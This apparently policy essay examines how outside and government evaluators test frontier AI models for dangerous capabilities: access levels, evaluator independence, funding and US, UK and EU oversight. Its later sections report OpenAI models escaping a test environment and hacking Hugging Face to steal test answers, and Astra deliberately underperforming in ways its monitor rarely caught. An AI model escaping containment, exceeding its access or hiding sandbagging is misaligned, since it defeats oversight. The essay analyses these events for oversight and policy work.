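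Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the wait runs past the launch, the public learns of a dangerous ability only after the model is on sale.

A less obvious problem is that companies often won't promise not to train on the test questions, as Brundage and colleagues note. Training on them could teach the next model the answers, so that the results overstate its ability, or teach it to refuse those particular questions, so that the results hide its ability.

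### Would outsiders miss what insiders find?

The laboratories' best objection is that outsiders are less able to elicit a model's capabilities, because they know the model less well and have less computing power and fewer staff. *Best Practice*, guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that without effective elicitation a test can badly underestimate a model. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators will often be short of resources.

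Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the laboratory's testers notice 80% of the time and a less well-equipped outsider 40% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm.

| Who tested and found nothing | Chance of missing a real crossing | Remaining chance that the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory alone | 20% | 2.2% |
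| Outsider alone | 60% | 6.3% |
| Both, independently | 12% | 1.3% |

In the earlier example, the public was better off with a positive finding once the chance that the model had the dangerous capability exceeded 2%. A clean result from the outsider alone leaves that chance at about 6%, so replacing the laboratory's testers would be a mistake. Clean results from both teams bring it below 2%. The gain from adding the outsider is smaller if both teams use the same public tests and share the same blind spots. If pressure to launch made the laboratory's testers no better than the outsider, two clean results would still leave a 3.8% chance.

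The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the laboratory's testers, but a weaker reason to let the laboratory decide whether the model has a dangerous capability, because an outsider making that decision could use everyone's results. The objection also applies only when an evaluator finds no dangerous capability. An evaluator who gets the model to do the dangerous thing has shown that it can, even with modest tools.

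Outsiders would be better at elicitation if they had more access. A right answer that a model gives only 1% of the time may take dozens of tries to see, but an evaluator who can read the model's output probabilities may spot it at once. With white-box access, an evaluator can train the model on similar problems to find out whether it already had the ability. Even a black-box test improves if the laboratory turns off its filters and supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

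Charnock and colleagues group these options into three access levels. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a big jump in ability. White-box access and comprehensive information might suit a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. A finding of no dangerous capabilities often clears the way for a release, so under their scheme there is a good argument for giving the people who check that finding the deepest access.

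Outsiders also have some advantages. Companies already pay penetration testers to break into their networks, and these testers find holes that skilled in-house teams missed, partly because they don't share those teams' assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum has observed that outsiders who follow an AI laboratory's written procedure often discover mistakes in how the laboratory carried it out.

### Letting outsiders in without letting secrets out

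Giving evaluators deeper access creates security risks beyond the theft of a model's weights. A version of a model that never refuses is dangerous to give to anyone. An evaluator who can read a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and one who visits several laboratories may unintentionally carry ideas between them.

Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can study a model's internals without taking a copy of it. They can run their experiments on the laboratory's computers and receive the results while the weights stay where they are. The laboratory can also make them work in a supervised room, give them accounts that expire, record everything they open and sue them if they leak. Banks, drug companies and nuclear plants use similar measures. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial with Anthropic and the British institute in which sealed hardware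 protected both the model and the test questions, though it involved only small systems not in commercial use.

These replies are convincing for grey-box access and for work on the laboratory's premises, but less so for unrestricted white-box access, where the methods are new and a single failure could do serious harm. But Anthropic already shares its full Risk Report widely among its staff, and letting a few vetted outsiders read it would add little risk. Supervising them properly takes time from the security staff, who are also busy before a launch.

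In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners ask for evaluators to have the same access as a laboratory's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' data. They would let the laboratory redact a report for a limited time to protect, for example, security or intellectual property. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. An evaluator with that right could warn a safety committee before a release, even if the contract delayed publication.

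### Keeping evaluators independent

Access doesn't help much if the evaluator is afraid to use it. The forum behind the letter, a group of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025 (Transluce's *Governance*). Under AEF-1, the laboratory may not control the evaluator, and payment may not depend on the result. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and have enough technical access for the question they are answering. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on what they could see or publish. A reader can learn from the checklist, for example, that the laboratory had a right to redact the report.

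*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the standard. The checklist covers only evaluators who work for the laboratory or a direct competitor at the time of the test, so it misses someone who left the laboratory last month, advised it last year or has a job offer from it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment there, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so in that case METR told readers more than the checklist required. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

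AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But an evaluator partly owned by a company's rival has a reason to judge that company too harshly.

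A cap on revenue from any one client would make an evaluator less afraid of losing a contract. Auditing rules in other fields often set the threshold for concern at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with seven equal clients would stay under 15%, but it would need ten to keep each at 10%, and so far only a few laboratories use outside evaluators regularly. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher cap, though an evaluator could also take on other kinds of client. A cap would not have affected METR's work at Anthropic, because METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, so it risks losing access rather than revenue.

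Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a laboratory and an organisation that evaluates it, address the conflict of interest that job offers create. OpenAI lists them among the protocols for its pilot. But only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models, and many of the best candidates come from the laboratories, so a two-year wait would keep out people who know the newest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks while someone else leads, and forbidding the lead auditor to own shares in the company being audited.

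They would also keep auditing strictly apart from consulting. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $27 million from it for consulting and $25 million for the audit, and some of its auditors were checking work the firm had helped design. The same could easily happen in AI, because laboratories hire outsiders to design specialist tests. A firm that designed a laboratory's biology test shouldn't later certify that the test was good enough. A ban on doing both would prevent that, but small evaluators would lose some of the income they need to survive without depending on a single client.

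### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Under all these rules, AI companies still choose their own assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company that spent $20 billion would contribute $10 million, enough for up to ten audits at the moderate level. The fund would also rotate assessors so that none became too close to one company.

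This would largely end shopping for a friendly evaluator, and an evaluator with bad news would no longer be criticising the client paying them. However, the laboratory would still decide what the evaluator could see, and a big contributor could threaten to leave a voluntary fund. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would both fund and accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help clients judge which evaluators are competent. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work".

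Philanthropy currently pays for much outside evaluation, which frees evaluators from depending on the laboratories' fees. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the donors and staff often have close ties to the industry. Those ties don't show that any particular result was wrong, but they do mean that a nonprofit evaluator isn't necessarily independent. A fund would have to check its donors' investments as well as its evaluators'.

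Insurers could pay for the evaluations instead of laboratories. An insurer that covers a laboratory loses money if it underestimates the danger and loses business if it exaggerates, so it wants an accurate answer. But it has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If the policy pays at most $1 billion and the harm is $200 billion, the insurer bears half a percent of the loss and would reasonably spend most of its effort on smaller, more likely accidents. Some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI.

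Alternatively, the government could set the level of risk it will accept in each area and license private technical specialists to verify that laboratories stay below it. But if laboratories could choose their verifier, the most lenient would attract the most business unless the government was willing to revoke its licence.

Some proposals would also protect a laboratory from lawsuits if it passed an audit, much like Delaware's safe harbors. This could backfire, because liability brings the laboratory's interest closer to the public's, and a legal shield would reduce that liability. Brundage and colleagues warn against offering broad protection in exchange for shallow audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. Evaluators have a better claim to some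 protection, because a laboratory could ruin a small nonprofit by suing over an honest report.

Someone also has to check whether the evaluators are any good. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. This would catch a lenient evaluator even if every contract was in order and nobody had a conflict of interest to disclose. Brundage and colleagues want many of the nonprofit's board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members.

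The American original has had mixed results. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following procedures mechanically and paying too little attention to detail, so inspection has exposed poor work but has not ended it. A body for AI would also have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists whose work it was meant to judge. And it would need new laws to enforce its decisions, since without them a laboratory could keep hiring an evaluator that the body had struck off.

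## The case for a public authority

Only a legislature can force a laboratory to obey an evaluator, and many people want it to go further and have a public body decide whether a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a laboratory that wrongly cleared its model bore 10% of the harm and everyone else bore 90%. They have no contract with the laboratory and no say in where it sets the threshold. On this view, a body that answers to them should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it should have the legal power to demand access and block a release.

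In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The coalition also wanted mandatory independent evaluations, because companies decide how much to reveal when disclosure is voluntary. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked his colleagues whether they trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

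The conflict of interest is one reason to prefer a public authority. Another is that setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities means choosing how much risk other people will run, and democracies usually leave that choice to someone voters can remove. A public body can also hold every laboratory in its country to the same threshold, so no laboratory loses customers to a laxer domestic rival by admitting that its model is dangerous. Governments also know things that private testers don't. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks because a company can't easily tell which facts about building a bomb are dangerous.

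### What Washington does now

President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). Trump established the present arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

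The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from public release as many summaries say, so the public may wait longer.

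Because the wording is "up to", a company that offers two days, or none, is still within the framework. The order also expressly rules out treating the framework as a licence requirement. The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it called "government overreach" (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

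The White House announced that it had finished its AI framework on time and discussed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) quotes an official who said that the fact that parts of it are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On paper, an American public body sets a capability threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, but only for cyberattacks and only when a company brings it a model. A finding that the model has crossed the threshold doesn't oblige the company to add safeguards or delay anything.

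The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. It tests models by agreement with the laboratories, sometimes before release, and tells them what it found. It sets no binding thresholds and can't stop a release. The June order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the standards institute that CAISI belongs to. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials evaluate models and what part CAISI plays (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

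### Eighteen days in June

The senators had in mind an episode that began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let Anthropic resume serving a few trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

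The government cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its refusals. A jailbreak is a weakness in the safeguards and doesn't show that the model has a new dangerous ability. Nobody outside the talks could tell what threshold the department had applied or what Anthropic had to show to get its models back.

According to Senator Warner's office, the senators think the process lacked published criteria, notice, a chance for the company to submit technical evidence, and a way to have the decision reconsidered. The signatories belong to the opposition party, and they concede in their letter that the administration may have had real security reasons. But their complaint is hard to dismiss, because officials who can switch off a product without naming a standard can also ignore a dangerous one without explanation.

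### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, has some of the most experienced public testers. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it tests what the laboratories agree to show it and gives them advice they are free to ignore. It also helps write common methods for testers through a network of ten members, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

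The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious large-scale harm. The company must evaluate such a model and reduce the risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

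Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, three times what a positive finding cost in the earlier example. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

A company doesn't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model, and the company itself is the first to judge whether the model is dangerous. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, each company defines its own tiers of risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

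The code does require signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmark tests. A company can also skip the independent tests if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

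Both exceptions are understandable, because retesting every minor update would waste scarce experts' time and a company can't hire outside testers when none are available. But the laboratory itself compares the new model with the older one. If it tests the new model badly and gets low scores, it can skip the outside test that might have exposed the mistake.

The Commission may soon use its new powers. In October its AI Office was already looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly within the month. Two days later it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

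These investigations would concern how the companies contained their agents, not whether a capability finding was right. Their outcome still matters for findings because lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers everything a laboratory does during testing, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model until the company starts selling it.

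| Body | Sets the threshold | Tests the model | Makes the finding | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, under the June order | Yes, for cyberattacks, in secret | If the company offers it | Yes, on whether a model is "covered" | No |
| CAISI | No | By agreement | No, it advises | No |
| US Commerce Department, export controls | No published one | Not required to | Case by case | Yes, in effect |
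| UK AI Security Institute | No | By agreement | No, it advises | No |
| European Commission | No, companies set their own | Yes, and can insist | Only if it steps in | Yes, mainly once a model is on sale |

### The bill the Senate blocked

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. One objection is enough to block such a request, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz, a co-sponsor of the bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, who spoke for it, are also Democrats.

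The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call doesn't mention any power to hold a model back until the board was satisfied. Much would therefore have depended on how the board enforced its standards.

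Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. He was negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. An early version would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also have let the secretary block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by the morning of Warner's attempt (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

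Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, from July 2026, would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health (Senator Warner's office, 2026). That wording covers elicitation, because a model would count as dangerous if a skilled person could get it to perform such tasks, even if it did poorly at them in an ordinary test. Companies would have to give the NSA the model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). However, they could release the model before the NSA finished testing it (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*).

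Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a tougher version in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some of the tests would be classified (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the department asked for, including weights and training data. Those that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

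At those minimum rates, a laboratory trying to avoid a positive finding that would cost it $200 million could defy Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for 200 days before the fines exceeded that amount. Under Warner's July bill, it could do so for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Regulators could set higher fines, and few companies would want an open dispute with the NSA, but fines near the minimum would be a weak deterrent.

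### Could an agency do the work?

The ordinary American federal pay scale tops out a little under $200,000 a year, and a good researcher at a laboratory can earn several times that. An agency that can't elicit a model's full abilities will issue negative findings because its testing is weak, and its official status will make those findings more persuasive than they should be. Britain's institute has had some success in recruiting. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some strong researchers will accept lower pay for this work.

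An agency with legal powers also needs fewer specialists than a laboratory does. It can order the laboratory's staff to run a test while agency officials watch, or appoint outside experts, as the Commission can. But it shouldn't delegate too much to the laboratory. Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certifying, which saves staff but reintroduces the conflict of interest.

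The objection that a public authority would be too slow is weaker than it sounds. After first suspecting that Astra was over the threshold, OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that it was. A 45-day public review that began on the day of that first suspicion would have added about three weeks. The rule for missed deadlines matters more. If the release can go ahead before the agency finishes, an overworked agency will approve models by default. If the release must wait, the laboratory bears the losses caused by the agency's staffing problems, and customers go without a useful tool. Waiting is safer for a model whose early scores are alarming, and a legislature could require it only for those models.

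In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and in May 2017 criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The theft is a good reason not to collect every laboratory's model weights in one government building, as Warner's July bill might in effect do. An agency can instead test a model on the laboratory's own computers, where the weights already are.

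Secrecy can also protect the agency from criticism. If both the threshold and the results are classified, voters can't tell whether officials did the job well, even though the main argument for a public authority is that it answers to voters. Canada's AI safety institute favours publishing the purpose and method of an evaluation and withholding only hazardous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. A similar approach would work for findings, since reporting that a model failed at a certain step after 100 attempts doesn't tell anyone how to perform it.

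### Does the government want a "no"?

Political pressure has already shaped the American tests. A draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but called it off, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives phoned him (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed allowed 30 days.

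Trump explained to reporters at the time that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). A board whose members serve fixed terms, the usual protection against political pressure, would help. But Trump has dismissed members of several boards that Congress meant to be independent, and a board can share the president's wish to beat China without any pressure from him.

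A public authority that wants its national laboratories to win has an interest in what it finds. Its officials may own no shares and gain nothing personally, so they would usually pass the ordinary legal test for disinterest. The earlier numbers give an idea of how much the institution's own interest could matter. Declaring the model dangerous cost $200 million and a wrong negative finding did $10 billion of harm, so the public's cut-off was 2% and the laboratory's was 20%. If half of the harm would fall abroad and a national authority counts only the $5 billion at home, its cut-off is 4%. If it also thinks that the delay would cost the country $300 million worth of its lead, it weighs $500 million against $5 billion and makes a positive finding only above 10%.

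These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that such an authority could be much better than the laboratory and still clear models that the world as a whole would want stopped. Whether the $300 million belongs in the calculation is debatable. If the country that took the lead would be less careful, losing the lead to it could make everyone less safe. But laboratories make the same argument about each other, and officials can convince themselves of it as easily as executives can.

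Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The NSA has a more specific interest in models that excel at cyberattacks, because part of its work is breaking into foreign computers. It may prefer a low threshold for calling a model "covered", because that label gets it an early look. But an agency that wants to use a dangerous ability has less reason to insist that the laboratory remove it.

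CAISI has a different conflict of interest. When the Commerce Department renamed it, the department also gave it the job of protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. Three months later, the center published an evaluation that found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The results may well be right, but they would be easier to trust if the tester had no duty to help one side.

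Governments have handled this kind of conflict before by separating promotion from regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave licensing to a new commission. Governments could do the same for AI by moving certification out of departments that buy models or promote exports and into a new body. This would remove the most direct conflicts, though the new body's budget would still come from politicians with an interest in the result.

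A second government could check the first. The European Commission has much less reason to want American laboratories to beat China, so it might notice a risk that the US government preferred to overlook. But it has its own interests, including those of European AI companies, which would benefit if their American rivals had to wait. Britain's incentives are less clear, since its government signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and hopes for investment from the industry its institute tests. If the US government and the Commission tested a model separately and neither found a dangerous capability, they would at least have different biases. American laboratories would have to give a foreign authority the same pre-release access as their own government, and no law yet requires this.

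## What laboratories' own findings show so far

If financial incentives bias laboratories towards finding no dangerous capabilities, their published findings should show some sign of it. Only a handful of those findings concern models close enough to a threshold for such a bias to matter. Nearly all of these have come from Anthropic and OpenAI since May 2025, and several went against the company's commercial interest.

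### Safeguards without proof of danger

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 on sale with what it called ASL-3 safeguards, which included tighter security around the model's weights and filters for weapons questions. Its policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model could give such help. In one trial, people without relevant expertise drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

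OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards anyway.

OpenAI has treated its main models this way since. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how OpenAI counts the evidence. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63% right, below the 80% expert score that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. A laboratory that wanted a negative finding could have reported only the 63%.

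Precautionary findings like these are better evidence of good faith than a finding about an obviously dangerous model, but they are weaker evidence if declaring a danger costs the company little. In the earlier example, a laboratory that counted only its own losses would declare a danger only above a 20% chance, and a company that says it can't rule a danger out may be acting on a lower chance than that. That cut-off assumed that a declaration cost $200 million. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both went on sale without delay, with extra safeguards. If those safeguards cost $10 million, the cut-off drops to 1%, and a purely selfish company would probably have been just as cautious.

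### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguard OpenAI left out

In November 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of its High level for cyberattack capability, but expected models to reach that level soon. It also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, judging it not consistent enough. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level.

Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive evidence of this and was taking a precaution. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests, and earlier models had failed at least one.

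To measure consistency, OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex attack flawed web applications, and they succeeded 90% and 87% of the time, respectively. The test used 34 applications with three tries at each, so if OpenAI tested both models the same way, they differed by about three successes out of 102. GPT-5.3-Codex was much stronger in simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. The positive finding on GPT-5.3-Codex therefore has decent support, but there is more doubt about whether the negative finding on GPT-5.2-Codex was right.

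A dispute followed over what the High level required. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a High model misbehaving inside the company, such as by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026)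 reports the Midas Project's response that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's critics have the stronger argument about the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, had already interpreted the text to mean that cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment, and it was not written to win a dispute. The wording doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

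A positive finding can also draw attention away from a negative one, as it did in this case. OpenAI declared the model High but avoided one of the consequences by separately concluding that the model lacked autonomy. It had weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the High rating.

### A break-in by models that OpenAI had not called Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a locked test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more capable unreleased model.

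Several outside experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level at which its framework calls for a halt to development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who thought a plain reading of the threshold supported that conclusion. The models had worked over a weekend without help and chained several unknown flaws together. But Johnston also saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have needed the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

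OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model was Critical. It promised a technical report after a review that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee. A laboratory can save as much by making no finding as by finding no dangerous capability, and outsiders then have no reasoning to criticise.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. Johnston pointed out that the models had clearly worked alone for a long time and asked where the missing safeguards were. The incident suggests that OpenAI should have been less comfortable making a safeguard depend on an ability it couldn't measure, though it doesn't prove that the company was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older model.

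### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

Thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI announced, against its own interests, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the slowdown that summer was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

The final finding depended on how hard OpenAI tried. For the browser test, its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke in after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they told Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A team that had stopped at 29 hours could have accurately reported that Astra had not broken into the public version.

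OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and by 8 September Astra was rolling out in ChatGPT (WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026)). The safeguards greatly limited what most customers could get. The ordinary version complied with 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, describes as an Astra model for research on such flaws.

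OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it declared Astra Critical, the finding that was supposed to trigger a halt. OpenAI says new security requirements were in place before the restart, which would satisfy the framework's purpose, but only OpenAI judged whether those requirements were good enough.

In the system card, OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in speeding up AI research. These two negative findings have drawn less attention.

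The biology finding rests on four tests, three of them new. Astra fell short of the warning level on all four. For example, its best score at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells was 0.45, and the warning level was 0.75. OpenAI set the warning levels after internal discussion and, for the new tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. It said the levels were difficult to set and expects to change them. It also says it began replacing the old tests before it started testing Astra. Astra had fallen short on the old tests too, so replacing them didn't change the finding.

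Negative findings on a model like Astra are also less reliable because it may be able to hide deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. It reports no sign that Astra did this in the real capability tests, but a low score from Astra is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than the same score from an older model.

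### When outside testers got different results

Laboratories seldom publish an outside team's numbers next to their own. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra:

| Model and ability | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, attacks with many stages | 12 of 15 scenarios | Irregular: none of its scenarios |
| Astra, attacks on hardened targets | Broke a browser and an operating system | Irregular: no success on fully hardened targets |
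| Astra, virology questions | 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct | SecureBio: 58%, leaving out refusals |

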